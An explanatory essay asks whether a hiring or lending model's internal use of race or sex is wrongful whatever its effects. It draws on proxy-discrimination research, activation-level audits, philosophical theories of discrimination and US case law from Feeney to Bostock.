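# Should a model's internal use of protected attributes count as wrongful whatever the outcome?

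## What it means for a model to use a protected attribute

A protected attribute is a trait, such as race, sex, religion or disability, that the law restricts as a basis for treating people differently. Banks, employers and insurers now sort many applications with machine-learning models, which are programs that derive rules from past cases. A model can infer a protected attribute even when no form mentions it. Researchers can examine a model's internals to test whether it represents an applicant's race or sex, and whether that representation changes its decisions. People disagree about what should follow from a positive result.

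Deciding by race may be wrong in itself, wrong only because of its effects on people, or wrong only when the decision maker cannot justify it. On the second view, a model's use of race wrongs nobody if its decisions fall equally on every group. Lawyers and philosophers developed these positions with human decision makers in mind, whose reasons outsiders mostly had to guess. Outsiders can experiment on a model's computations to check whether it "uses" race, provided they agree on what that means.

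### From application to decision

A neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI systems, works only on numbers. A bank's scoring network might take in an applicant's income, years in their current job, and postcode, with the postcode written as a row of zeros and a 1 marking the area. The network multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. Repeating this with many different sets of weights produces a new layer of numbers, which the network uses to compute the next layer in the same way. The numbers between input and output are called activations. The network's output is a single score, and the bank approves everyone above a cut-off. A training procedure, not a person, sets the weights, adjusting them a little at a time until the scores fit what happened to past applicants.

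A language model screening a résumé cuts it into word fragments, turns each fragment into a long list of numbers, and passes the lists through dozens of layers, which add information from elsewhere in the document. The last layer produces a score for every possible next word. If the employer has instructed the model to answer "Yes" or "No" to an interview, the word it produces is the decision.

Training fits a model's weights to past records, and any pattern that improves the fit tends to end up in the weights, so deleting the race field does not remove race from the model. Suppose that a bank's loan officers used to turn down Black applicants more often, and that the bank now trains a model on their decisions without the race field. In a segregated city, postcode carries much of the same information, so the model learns to use postcode as it would have used race, even if nobody intends it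 to. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz 2022), a survey of rival definitions, reports that few researchers favour deletion, for this reason. It is also hard to know which other fields to delete. According to *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a US law review article, commonly suspected proxies such as postcode, income and criminal history may track race less closely than online purchases or location data do.

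Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, demonstrate the effect with a public dataset of roughly 48,000 people. They imagined a bank that lends to anyone whose predicted income exceeds $50,000. They removed the gender column and then trained a decision tree, a model made up of a branching series of yes-or-no questions. The tree's first question concerned relationship status, a field whose possible values included "husband" and "wife", which indicate gender.

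### Input, inference, encoding and use

Talk of a model "using" race runs together four different facts.

Race is an *input* if the model receives a field that records it. A list of the fields settles the matter.

Race is open to *inference* if the other fields predict it. Whether they do depends on the data and the population, even before anyone has built a model. The strength of the prediction can also vary by place. Tschantz points out that a correlation could be strong in Atlanta and absent across Georgia as a whole.

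A model *encodes* race if someone can recover race from its activations, whether or not any decision depends on it. Researchers usually test for this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the attribute from the activations.

A model makes *internal use* of race when its representation of race, or of a close stand-in for it, affects its decisions. Showing this requires an intervention, which means changing an input or the model's activations to see whether the decision changes too.

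Each of the first three can be true of a model that does not use the attribute. A model may receive a race field that training has given a weight of zero. A language model may represent an applicant's sex because it helps predict the next pronoun, yet make the same interview decisions for men and women. A model can also use an attribute it does not receive as an input, which is the risk for the bank that deleted the column. The word "proxy", which means a feature or internal computation that stands in for a protected attribute, can cause the same confusion. Tschantz contrasts the sentence "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" with the sentence "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race". Someone can establish the correlation in the first from a census, but needs access to the model to establish the second.

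*Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), a companion paper on privacy by Datta's group, proposes restricting the use of sensitive information rather than the ability to infer it. The reason is practical. A firm with detailed records will always be able to infer some sensitive facts about its customers, so a rule against that ability would be unworkable. The paper instead asks that a system "simulate ignorance", either by never inferring such facts or by inferring them and keeping them out of the decision.

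An experiment on résumé screening shows how the four facts can combine. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added a line to anonymised résumés listing membership of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or predominantly White (Georgetown or Emory). Race was not an input, but the language models could infer it from the college, and they favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. That gap alone does not prove that the models used race, since colleges also differ in prestige. Karvonen and Marks therefore used a separate set of synthetic applications to find the direction in which activations for Black and White applicants differed on average, then moved every résumé's activations to the midpoint along that direction. The gap shrank, typically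 to under 2.5 per cent. Because the synthetic applications named no colleges, the direction is unlikely to have captured prestige, so the result is good evidence that the models both encoded race and used it.

### Four models of a bank

Datta and colleagues clarify what "use" means with four small decision trees for approving home loans. In their example, a bank serves two predominantly White postcodes, W1 and W2, and two predominantly Black ones, B1 and B2. The bank also records whether each applicant's interest in the loan is high or low, and interest is unrelated to race.

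The paper gives no head counts, so this example uses simple ones to make the trees easier to compare. There are 100 White and 100 Black applicants living in completely segregated postcodes. Each group is split evenly between its two areas, and half the people in every area are keen on a loan.

In **explicit use**, the bank decides by race, offering loans to all 100 White applicants and to no Black applicants. A tester could expose this from outside by submitting the same application twice, changing only the race.

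**Postcode in place of race.** The bank approves W1 and W2 and refuses B1 and B2. All 200 people get the same answers as before. Race is no longer an input, but anyone who compares approvals by race will easily see the pattern.

**Postcode unrelated to race.** The bank approves W1 and B1, which might be suburbs, and refuses W2 and B2, which might be in the city. Now 50 White and 50 Black applicants succeed. The bank decides every case by postcode, and it could still infer an applicant's race from the postcode. But whether a postcode is in the suburbs or the city does not predict race, so Datta and colleagues do not count this as using race. Given enough fields, a model's inputs will predict almost any protected attribute, and banning every field that does so would rule out most machine learning.

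**Masked proxy use.** The bank approves keen applicants from the White postcodes and unkeen applicants from the Black ones, and refuses everybody else.

| | Keen on a loan | Not keen | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 50 approved | 50 refused | 50 of 100 |
| Black applicants | 50 refused | 50 approved | 50 of 100 |

The totals satisfy demographic parity, the condition that groups receive favourable decisions at equal rates. Yet changing only an applicant's postcode to one from the other group's area would reverse the decision for each of the 200 applicants. These figures follow the tree in the paper's diagram. The paper's text describes the rule more loosely, as a bank lending to White applicants and also to people with low interest. Taken literally, that rule would produce 100 White approvals and 50 Black ones, so the totals would not mask the disparity.

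Approvals by race are identical here and at the bank that sorts by suburb, 50 and 50, but the two banks make their decisions differently. At the suburban bank, moving an applicant from W1 to B1 changes nothing. An auditor who thought to break down the masking bank's figures by interest would quickly discover the masking, since every keen White applicant succeeds and every keen Black applicant fails. That check is easy with two fields, but with thousands of features an auditor has no such hint about where to look, so Datta and colleagues argue for examining the computation itself.

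The masking bank also chose its mask deliberately, since people with little interest in a loan are less likely to take one up. If 40 of the 50 keen White applicants accept their offers and only 5 of the 50 unkeen Black applicants do, the bank has made the same number of offers to each group but has eight White borrowers for every Black one. So the example is not a pure case of use without bad effects. For a pure case, the bank would have to sort by a trait that doesn't affect what an approval is worth, such as whether the applicant's house number is odd or even. It would again approve 50 applicants from each group, and all 200 decisions would still depend on a stand-in for race, but borrowing need not differ between the groups.

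### What the law calls these cases

US law divides discrimination into two categories. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means a neutral practice that harms one group more and lacks sufficient justification. In lending, the justification has to be a legitimate business one (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The nearest European and British counterparts are direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is less favourable treatment because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination is a neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage and is not a proportionate means to a legitimate aim.

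Explicit use of race is the textbook case of disparate treatment. Using postcode in place of race could count as disparate treatment or disparate impact. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* traces the legal worry about proxies to two sources. A proxy may be functionally equivalent to race, which would make using it a kind of disparate treatment, or it may simply correlate with race closely enough to produce unequal results.

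The second category, disparate impact, now matters much less for American banks. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer credit, has removed it from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective 21 July 2026 (the law firm Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers, represented by the National Consumer Law Center, sued over the credit rule in October (Rouzer).

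### Where use and disparity come apart

The four banks vary in whether race or a stand-in for it drives the decisions and in whether approval rates differ. They cover three of the four possible combinations, and a well-known employment case can illustrate the fourth.

| | Rates differ between groups | Rates are equal |
|---|---|---|
| **Race or a stand-in drives decisions** | Explicit use; postcode in place of race (100 against 0) | Masked proxy use (50 against 50) |
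| **Neither drives decisions** | None of the four banks; a diploma requirement that fewer Black applicants meet | Postcode unrelated to race (50 against 50) |

The diploma example comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 case in which the US Supreme Court introduced disparate impact. Duke Power required a high-school diploma for its better positions. Black workers were less likely to have one, and Datta and colleagues recount that it had little to do with competence in those jobs.

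It is debatable whether the diploma belongs in the bottom row. It could be called a proxy because it correlates with race, but many people of each race have a diploma and many do not, so sorting by diploma is very different from sorting by race. Tschantz gives a clearer example of something that correlates with race without standing in for it. A model that uses a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele to predict sickle-cell anaemia is hardly using the test as a proxy for race, because the allele bears on the disease far more directly than race does. Many cases between that test and a fully segregated postcode are doubtful, and neither programmers nor courts have an agreed definition of a racial proxy that would settle them.

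Judging wrongdoing by use or by disparity gives the same result in the top-left and bottom-right cells. On either test, a bank that approves 100 White applicants and no Black ones acts wrongly, and the bank that sorts by suburb does not. The tests give different results in the other two cells. Someone who holds that use is wrong in itself must condemn the masking bank despite its equal totals, and has to explain what, if anything, was wrong with the diploma rule. Someone who judges by disparity alone would object to the diploma rule but not to the masking bank, at least while approvals are the outcome that counts. Someone who asks for a justification would fault the diploma rule because the employer could learn so little from a diploma about how well a person would do the work. They would also ask the masking bank why it turned away every keen Black applicant, which its approval figures cannot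 explain.

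## The moral case that use is wrong whatever its effects

Anyone who condemns the masking bank despite its equal totals needs a reason that does not depend on totals. Philosophers have looked for one in cases where discrimination leaves nobody worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* describes a man who fires an employee because he dislikes women. She soon finds a better-paid job. He persuades everyone that her work was poor, nobody learns his real motive, and the firing does not lower the position of women as a group. He still seems to have wronged her. Some people who judge discrimination by its effects reply that the man has a bad character but did not act wrongly. If they are mistaken, something other than harm can make discrimination wrong, perhaps the man's state of mind, the social meaning of what he did, or a failure to give the woman the standing and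 freedom of an equal.

A hiring example can test each of these ideas. Suppose a small company uses a model to score applications from 0 to 100 and interviews everyone who reaches 70. The company doesn't give the model applicants' sex, but the model infers it from details in the CV, and its representation of sex takes three points off every woman's score. Ana would otherwise have scored 71, but she scores 68, gets no interview, and finds a better job a week later. Nobody at the company intended the deduction or knows about it.

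Another applicant, Beth, scores 57 after the deduction instead of 60. Her outcome is the same, since 60 would also have missed the cut-off. But a manager who fires a woman for being a woman seems to discriminate against her even if his superior would have fired her the same day for leaking trade secrets. So anyone who thinks the wrong lies in how a decision is made has to take Beth's complaint seriously as well as Ana's.

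### Contempt and disregard

The legal philosopher Larry Alexander (1992), in *What Makes Wrongful Discrimination Wrong*, started from the premise that people have equal moral worth. He argued that discrimination is wrong in itself when someone acts on a false judgment that another person or group is worth less. This wrong requires a mind that holds that belief. A man who fires a woman because he thinks women matter less wrongs her even if she benefits. An employer who avoids hiring women because he expects them to take more leave need not hold that belief, so under this theory his expectation alone does not make the decision wrong in itself.

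A hypothetical case raises a problem for this account. Suppose that animals have the same moral status as humans, and that two scientists perform the same painful experiments on them. One does so because he wrongly believes that animals matter less. The other does so even though he knows that they matter equally. Only the first holds a false belief about moral worth, yet he does not seem to show the animals less respect than the second does. So the false belief cannot be what makes the treatment disrespectful.

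Benjamin Eidelson's *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) avoids the problem by looking at how people deliberate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his theory, respecting someone as an equal means trying to find out their interests and giving those interests the same weight as anyone else's. Both scientists fail to do this, and so does the man who fires the woman, because he treats her sex as a reason to discount her interests when it isn't one. Eidelson regards it as worse to accept that someone is your equal and disregard them anyway. But carelessness about a person's interests can be enough for disrespect, even without hatred or a false belief, which makes the theory easier to apply to organisations.

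Both theories face the objection that motives affect how we should judge a person, not whether the act was permissible. Rescuing a drowning stranger is permissible even if the rescuer does it in the hope of a reward. Perhaps the man who fired the woman likewise did something permissible for a bad reason. Alexander later accepted this argument and gave up the view that disrespect makes discrimination wrong. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, the best-known recent defender of the principle that motives do not affect permissibility, makes an exception for discrimination. Employers have wide discretion to dismiss people, but a dismissal that would otherwise fall within that discretion can become impermissible because the reason was the employee's sex.

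The exception looks arbitrary unless something explains it. Garrett Cullity and Daniel Wodak have proposed that disrespectful attitudes, when people act on them against a marginalised group, partly constitute the group's low standing. That would explain why motives matter so much here, but it also ties the wrong to the group's position in society, so it gives weaker grounds for saying that the masking bank wronged a White applicant it turned down.

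### A model has no attitudes

Neither theory gives Ana a complaint against the model itself. Subtracting three points is not a judgment about women's worth, and the model gives no weight to anyone's interests, including men's.

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, connects this difficulty to a dispute about what it means to treat someone worse "because of" a trait. She imagines Jack, an employer choosing between Jane, who is White, and Jamal, who is Black. Jack sincerely rejects race as a consideration, but Jamal's race unconsciously makes him seem less qualified to Jack, who hires Jane. Jack has not discriminated because of race if that means taking race as one's own reason, but he has if it means that race caused the worse treatment. On the first reading, machine-learning systems hardly ever discriminate, since they have no reasons of their own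 and someone would have to instruct them to find stand-ins for race. On the second, which Hellman prefers, a model can discriminate just as Jack did.

Hellman leaves open whether some of a model's processing might resemble acting for a reason closely enough to count. On one common account, someone acts on a woman's sex if they represent her as a woman and treat that as a reason to treat her worse. An auditor could show that the company's model represents Ana's sex and that this representation lowers her score. But lowering her score is different from treating her sex as a reason to lower it, and it is hard to see what experiment on activations could distinguish the two.

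On Eidelson's view of unconscious bias, a representation can work as a motivating reason without the person's awareness, so Jack discriminates after all. If so, the model's lack of awareness cannot be what excuses it. The remaining difference is that Jack owes Jamal equal consideration, whereas a model owes nobody anything.

The company chose the model, the training records and the cut-off. If respect includes trying to find out how a decision affects people, then a company that checks whether its model saves money, but never whether it marks women down, has given women's interests too little weight. The philosopher Sophia Moreau describes a comparable case in *Faces of Inequality*, in which three employers keep using a promotion test that minority candidates find much harder to pass, although a fairer test exists. The first knows about the alternative but does not want the cost or trouble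 of changing. The second suspects that there might be one and avoids looking. The third has never thought about it, because he seldom thinks of minority employees as people who deserve promotion. Moreau argues that all three fail in the same way to see others as equals, although only the first knows that he could avoid the harm.

This reply is strongest once an audit has found the deduction, because the company can then correct the model, retrain it or stop using it. Correction need not be difficult, since Karvonen and Marks shrank the gap in their résumé-screening models with a simple adjustment to activations. If the company keeps using the model unchanged, the three-point deduction becomes its own policy. On Eidelson's theory, it does not matter whether the company keeps the model because of the deduction or in spite of it. Either way, the company knows that women lose points for being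 women and has decided that avoiding the trouble of fixing this matters more.

On this reply, though, the wrong is adopting or keeping the model, and what an auditor finds inside it is evidence about that choice. Two companies could run identical models, yet only one would wrong its applicants if only one had reason to suspect a problem. A company could also weigh everyone's interests equally and still keep the model, for instance if every available alternative treated applicants worse. The reply also does little to support Alexander's original theory, because a company that keeps a biased model to save money need not believe that women are worth less than men.

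### What a hidden deduction expresses

A theory that does not depend on anyone's attitudes might seem better suited to models. Hellman (2008), in *When is Discrimination Wrong?*, also starts from equal moral worth and argues that distinguishing among people is wrong when it demeans any of them. Because of their history, some traits carry a meaning that others lack. An employer who dismisses a woman for her sex treats her as a lesser person, while dismissing her for the number of syllables in her surname would be absurd but not demeaning. To demean someone, an act must express that they are worth less, and the person doing it must usually have the power to put them down. An employee who spits at her boss insults him but usually does not lower his status. An act can demean someone without intent or hurt feelings, because its meaning depends on how people can reasonably interpret it in context.

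Hellman's 2025 paper applies this to algorithms. Sex must be among the causes of the worse treatment, and if the model relies on some other feature, that feature must express much the same thing as sex does. Her example is a hiring system that marked down graduates of Wellesley and Smith, two women's colleges. Sex affects who attends Wellesley, and it is widely known as a women's college, so excluding its graduates expresses much the same thing as excluding women. Postcode is a closer case because it is very different from race, but the well-known history of refusing loans to Black neighbourhoods gives its use in lending a racial meaning. She reaches the opposite conclusion about a university that favours applicants whose parents did not attend college, even if it does so to admit more Black and Latino students, because the preference is much less likely to express contempt for anyone.

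When a feature passes both tests, Hellman thinks we should require the same strong justification for using it as we would for using a person's sex directly. The company will often lack such a justification but might sometimes have one, so her view does not condemn every use of a protected attribute.

People recognise all these features, but the model that scored Ana may have none of them. It might infer her sex by combining hundreds of weak cues, such as her choice of verbs, a netball club and a gap between jobs, into a pattern of activations that has no name. Nobody could see an insult in that pattern, and Ana's rejection email is the same as everyone else's, so it is hard to say what her treatment expresses, or to whom.

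One possible reply is that a practice has the meaning an informed observer would see in it, even before anyone finds out about it. On this view, taking three points off for being a woman is demeaning even while it stays hidden. Some philosophers who share Hellman's general approach define social meaning this way, as the attitude an observer could reasonably attribute to someone given the full context. But the reply works more easily for people than for models. A cruel letter insults its subject even if it stays in a locked drawer, because somebody wrote it. If a model learned the three-point deduction without anyone writing it, an informed observer would have to decide whose attitude the deduction showed.

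If the meaning instead requires an actual audience, the results are strange. A company could avoid demeaning people by making its model harder to inspect, and an audit could make a model demeaning without changing its weights. A defender of the theory could accept part of this, because keeping the model after the audit shows that it marks women down has a public meaning of its own. Eidelson's theory also condemns the company's decision to keep it.

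Meaning also may not matter apart from harm and attitudes. Suppose a tourist innocently uses a word that is a slur in the local language, and nobody minds. The word has a disrespectful meaning, but it is unclear whether the tourist has done anything wrong. The same doubt applies to a model that nobody designed to demean women and whose deduction nobody notices. Andrea Sangiovanni has answered that demeaning treatment can itself harm someone, by denying them recognition in their dealings with the person who demeans them. That is plausible for the woman whose boss fired her for her sex, but less so for Ana, who never dealt with anyone at the company.

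### Standing and freedom

Moreau agrees that discriminatory acts often send messages, but thinks Hellman's theory relies too heavily on them. Many restaurants require waitresses to wear tight clothes and high heels while the men wear what is comfortable. The dress code sends a message about women, but it also makes it harder for them to move around at work and gives them less say over how they look. It would have these effects whatever message it sent. Moreau also argues that the power to put someone down depends more on social group than on job title. A White employee who spits at a Black boss in front of White colleagues can lower the boss's standing.

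Moreau's own theory is that discrimination wrongs people when it fails to treat them as equals. One way it can do this is by subordinating them, or helping to keep their group in a lower position across society. A subordinated group typically has less power than others, and people are less ready to believe its members or defer to them. Stereotypes make this seem reasonable, and everyday arrangements suit other people in ways that are easy to miss. Moreau's examples include a spacewalk by two women that NASA cancelled in 2019 because it had too few suits in the right sizes, having stopped ordering small ones in the 1990s to save money. This could happen without anyone thinking less of women.

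Of the ideas so far, subordination fits machine learning best, because a rule or practice can subordinate people without anyone's contempt. But whether a practice subordinates people also depends on what it does. The model that scored Ana could keep women out of a whole line of work if hundreds of employers bought it, but it changes almost nothing at one small company. Kassam and Marino (2022), in *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, go further and judge an algorithm by whether its use worsens or reduces racial inequality. Moreau does not reduce everything to consequences, since she thinks a single act can mark someone out as inferior. But that again raises the question of how an unseen deduction could mark someone out, and to whom.

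Her other main idea, deliberative freedom, bears more directly on Ana's case. It is the freedom to decide how to live without having to treat certain traits, or other people's assumptions about them, as drawbacks, and without having them constantly in mind. Moreau illustrates it with Charlie Craig and David Mullins, a gay couple in Colorado whom a baker refused a wedding cake on religious grounds. Another shop then made them a beautiful cake for free. In their view this did not undo what had happened, because the refusal had already made their sexuality an issue in planning their wedding. If they are right, Ana's better job does not settle her complaint either.

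But Craig and Mullins knew why the baker had turned them away, whereas as far as Ana could tell, her sex never became an issue in her search for work. Moreau answers some cases of this kind by arguing that a person who merely believes she is free is not free. If every landlord in a neighbourhood refuses tenants of her ethnicity, she cannot really choose to live there, whatever she believes. Her ignorance makes no difference because she has no other option in the area. One refusal was enough for Craig and Mullins because they had to live with the knowledge of it. Ana has no such knowledge, and she was not shut out of the whole job market. She unknowingly lost a fair chance at one particular job. Moreau could count that as a loss of freedom, but it is a much smaller loss than in either of her examples.

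Not every such loss violates a right. Someone who cannot raise the money for a pilgrimage bears a burden because of her religion, but nobody has wronged her. Moreau asks whether the loss shows a failure to respect the person as someone capable of running her own life. She gives particular weight to whether the burden comes from the person's own choices or from other people's assumptions about her, but also considers the interests of everyone else affected. Ana's case is strong on this test if the model learned its deduction from managers who assumed that women were less able. Her claim is less clear if the model learned from accurate performance records, because the deduction may not reflect anyone's assumptions.

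### Every prediction generalises

A more familiar complaint is that the model scored Ana as a woman and not as an individual. But everything else in her score is also based on data about other people. If the model deducts points for frequent job changes, that is because of how previous applicants with similar histories turned out.

The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson, in *Algorithmic Bias*, shows this with a simple program that predicts whether someone is good with computers. It places the person on a line by age, finds the nearest people whose abilities are already on record, and predicts that the person is like most of them. If most of an older person's neighbours are bad with computers, the program predicts that this person is too. Its code contains no stereotype about old people. The same procedure, given length and width, distinguishes skis from snowboards. Johnson holds that bias in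 this broad sense exists wherever people or machines draw conclusions about new cases from old ones, and that much of it is harmless.

A model that uses more detail still generalises from a group to an individual. One that drops sex and predicts from engineers with five years' experience and two career breaks is only using a smaller group. If generalising were wrong in itself, lenders and employers could hardly predict anything about anyone.

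On Eidelson's account, treating someone as an individual requires giving reasonable weight to the available evidence of how she has shaped her own life, and not treating her choices as though her group had settled them for her. A decision maker may still generalise and use statistics alongside that evidence. An employer who rejected Ana on her sex alone, without reading her CV, would clearly fail this test. A model that uses everything in her CV and then deducts three points may well pass it, because her own record still determines nearly all of her score. The test applies to any crude generalisation, so an employer who ignored her record and judged her by her parents' income would also fail, though income is not a protected attribute.

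So respect for individuals gives employers a reason to read people's records, but it does not explain what is special about sex. The explanation has to come from one of the other ideas, such as what the use of sex expresses or the stereotypes it supports. The explanation cannot be that sex is useless for prediction, because, as Hellman points out, race and sex often help to predict what banks and employers want to know, and law and morality restrict their use even then. Moreau adds that a true generalisation can still help to keep a group down. She accepts that relying on a stereotype is sometimes necessary and harmless, but she criticises people whose job is to attend to someone's actual circumstances and who consult the stereotype instead.

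### Use that nobody knew about

On Alexander's original theory, the company has done nothing intrinsically wrong while the deduction remains undiscovered, because nobody there has judged women to be worth less. On Eidelson's theory, the company may already have wronged Ana if it never thought to test its model. If it tested carefully and still missed the deduction, a faulty model has harmed her, but the company has not disregarded anyone.

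Hellman's first condition holds from the day the company starts using the model, since the model lowers women's scores because of their sex whether or not anyone knows. Her second condition may not hold until somebody could interpret what the company is doing, unless an imaginary informed observer is enough to satisfy it.

Moreau separates whether a practice wrongs people from who deserves blame for it. An employer can be blameless and still have to bear the cost of putting things right. Of the four theories, hers therefore most clearly allows that wholly innocent use can wrong an applicant. But on her theory the wrong depends on what the practice does to the applicant's freedom or her group's standing, so it gives only uncertain support to the view that internal use is wrong whatever its effects.

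Moreau also doubts that innocent ignorance is common, because employers know which groups have faced exclusion and can usually get the information to check their own policies. That is reasonable for a promotion test, where anyone can count how many people of each race pass, but less convincing for masked proxy use, which leaves those figures equal. A bank could compare its approval rates every month and still run a masking model in good faith for years. Its ignorance would be harder to excuse if it had cheap, reliable tools for examining the model's activations and chose not to use them.

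## Laws that forbid unequal treatment without asking about effects

American lawyers usually say that disparate treatment has to be intentional, but judges have used the language of intention for three different tests. Under the first, a court looks at whether the purpose was to disadvantage a group. Under the second, it looks at whether a rule sorts people by race or sex, whatever the purpose. Under the third, known as but-for causation, it considers whether someone would have been treated better if their race or sex had been different. The intent requirement therefore may not protect a company that knows nothing about its model's three-point deduction.

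A manager who throws away every woman's application fails all three tests, so courts have seldom had to distinguish between them. The tests give different results for the model that scored Ana. Her sex kept her from getting an interview, but nobody wrote a rule about women or wanted to hold them back.

The relevant law also depends on who uses the model. The Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution binds state governments, and the federal government has an equivalent duty. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids private employers from discriminating against any individual "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

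### Acting because of a group or in spite of it

Suppose first that a state agency uses Ana's model. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a test for police recruits that White candidates passed at a higher rate than Black candidates, because nobody had shown that racial discrimination played a part in its design. Three years later, in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney*, the Court defined discriminatory purpose.

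Massachusetts ranked every veteran who passed a civil-service exam above everyone who had not served, and more than 98 per cent of the state's veterans were men. On each of 50 sample lists of candidates, at least one woman had lost her place to a veteran with a lower score. Helen Feeney, who challenged the law, argued that the legislature must have intended such an inevitable result. The Supreme Court agreed that legislators could foresee the result, but held that a discriminatory purpose means choosing or reaffirming a policy at least partly "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. Inevitable harm can support an inference of purpose, but the Court found that this law's history pointed to a wish to help veterans of either sex. Justice Marshall dissented, arguing that when harm is so foreseeable and so lopsided, the state should have to prove that sex played no part.

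Under this definition, almost no one involved in Ana's rejection acted with a discriminatory purpose. The developer wanted scores that fitted past records, and the agency wanted to read fewer CVs. An audit that finds the deduction doesn't by itself change this. If the agency keeps the model because a new one would be expensive, it does so in spite of the effect on women. The agency would still be acting wrongly under Eidelson's theory, but not under the definition in *Feeney*.

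However, the Court considered purpose only after deciding that the veterans' law did not sort people by sex, either openly or covertly. If Massachusetts had passed a law deducting points from women's exam scores, it could not have defended that law by saying it regretted the effect. Whether the agency can rely on "in spite of" therefore depends on whether a deduction the model learned counts as a sex-based rule.

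### When a rule counts as a classification

Under *Feeney*, a racial classification is presumptively invalid whatever the motive behind it. To keep one, a government has to survive strict scrutiny by proving that the classification is necessary to a compelling interest and narrowly tailored to it. Classifications by sex also require an exceedingly persuasive justification. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Court ruled against universities that considered applicants' race to admit diverse classes, even though their aim was not hostile.

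Harvard's admissions officers knew many applicants' race and had a policy of considering it. A state agency whose model gave weight to a race field would be in a similar position. If the model infers race from other fields, though, there is no explicit racial category. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) reports that most scholars have assumed that leaving out protected attributes is enough to avoid disparate treatment under US law, unless someone deliberately picks inputs that disadvantage a group. *Beyond Intent*, a Harvard Law Review note on software that predicts reoffending, objects that searching for explicit categories protects programs that rely on proxies for race.

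A judge could avoid that result by calling the learned deduction a covert classification, since a model that detects women and subtracts three points sorts by sex just as much as a form that asks for it. But the covert classifications the Court had in mind in *Feeney* were pretexts, and a pretext requires someone with a motive to hide. Justice Stevens, who agreed with the decision, doubted that looking for a covert classification was any different from looking for a discriminatory purpose. If he was right, a rule nobody designed cannot be a covert classification.

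The justices also looked at whom the Massachusetts law hurt to decide what it sorted people by. By Stevens's figures, it disadvantaged 2,954,000 women but also 1,867,000 men, too many men for the law to be a disguised preference for them. The same test would clear the masking bank, because it turned down equal numbers of Black and White applicants.

### How much race is too much

In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), six U.S. Supreme Court justices restated how much race may influence a government decision. A federal judge had found that Louisiana's congressional map probably broke the Voting Rights Act because only one of its six districts had a Black majority. The legislature then drew a second majority-Black district, which stretched about 250 miles from Shreveport to Baton Rouge. The six justices called the state's attempt to comply understandable but struck down the new map, holding that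 the Act had not required the second district.

The majority wrote that letting race "play any part in government decisionmaking" departs from the rule that applies in almost every other context. In redistricting, challengers must show that race was the predominant consideration. Elsewhere, any use of race generally triggers strict scrutiny. Outside voting, the Court has recognised only preventing imminent danger in prisons and remedying specific past instances of unlawful discrimination as interests that can satisfy that test. So a state agency whose model used race could not defend it by showing that race moved the scores by only a point or two. But the majority was writing about deliberate choices. It said Louisiana's "underlying goal was racial", and it did not consider a case in which race affected a decision without any official intending it.

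The court also distinguished knowing about race from acting on it. A legislature may draw a map to help Republicans even if it knows that the state's most loyal Democrats are Black. Anyone who suspects that race rather than party determined a map has to disentangle the two, for example by producing an alternative map that meets all the state's political aims equally well. The same distinction applies to models, which can encode race without using it. A court that applied this approach to models might expect an auditor to show that the model could do its job equally well without using race.

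The majority discussed a different kind of algorithm, hypothetical mapping software whose criteria the legislature chooses and ranks. If such software produced many maps with majority-minority districts and the state rejected them all without a legitimate reason, a court could infer a racial motive. That inference depends on what people did with the software's output. Nobody selects a trained network's criteria one by one, so there is no comparable list of human choices.

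Such an inference also spares judges what the majority called the "fraught enterprise" of deciding whether the legislature as a body, some of its members or its hired mapmaker acted on race. Justice Kagan, dissenting, called proof of the legislators' motives "well-nigh impossible". Six weeks after the judgment, the Justice Department opinion *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (Office of Legal Counsel, 2026) drew on it in opposing holding employers liable for effects alone.

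### Changing one thing at a time

*Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020) bears on the private company that rejected Ana. In that case, six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that an employer who fires someone for being gay or transgender does so "because of" sex, which Title VII forbids. Their test was to change one thing at a time and see whether the outcome changes. Gerald Bostock said his employer had fired him for being gay. If so, he would have kept his job had he been a woman attracted to men. His sexuality would also help explain the firing, but an event can have several but-for causes.

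An intervention on a model works in nearly the same way. If the model represented Ana as a man and everything else stayed the same, she would score 71 and get her interview. Beth would score 60 and still miss the cut-off, so her sex was not a but-for cause of her rejection. She might still have a claim, because Congress amended Title VII in 1991 to let workers win by showing that sex was a "motivating factor" in a decision. Even then, an employer that proves it would have rejected her anyway doesn't have to hire her or pay damages.

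Treating groups equally is no defence. In *Bostock*, the Court imagined an employer who fires Hannah for being insufficiently feminine and Bob for being insufficiently masculine. He may treat men and women equally as groups, but he has broken the law twice. If an employer used the masking bank's rule to choose whom to interview, taking keen White applicants and unkeen Black ones, each of the 100 people it turned away could say they would have been chosen had they been of the other race. *Bostock* therefore comes closer than the constitutional cases to condemning internal use whatever its effects.

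But the Court also said that disparate treatment must be intentional. It described the violation in two ways, as though they were equivalent: an employer intentionally relies on someone's sex, or the employer would have chosen differently if that person's sex had been different. Both descriptions fit the employers in *Bostock*, who did not dispute why they had fired people, but only the second fits the company that rejected Ana.

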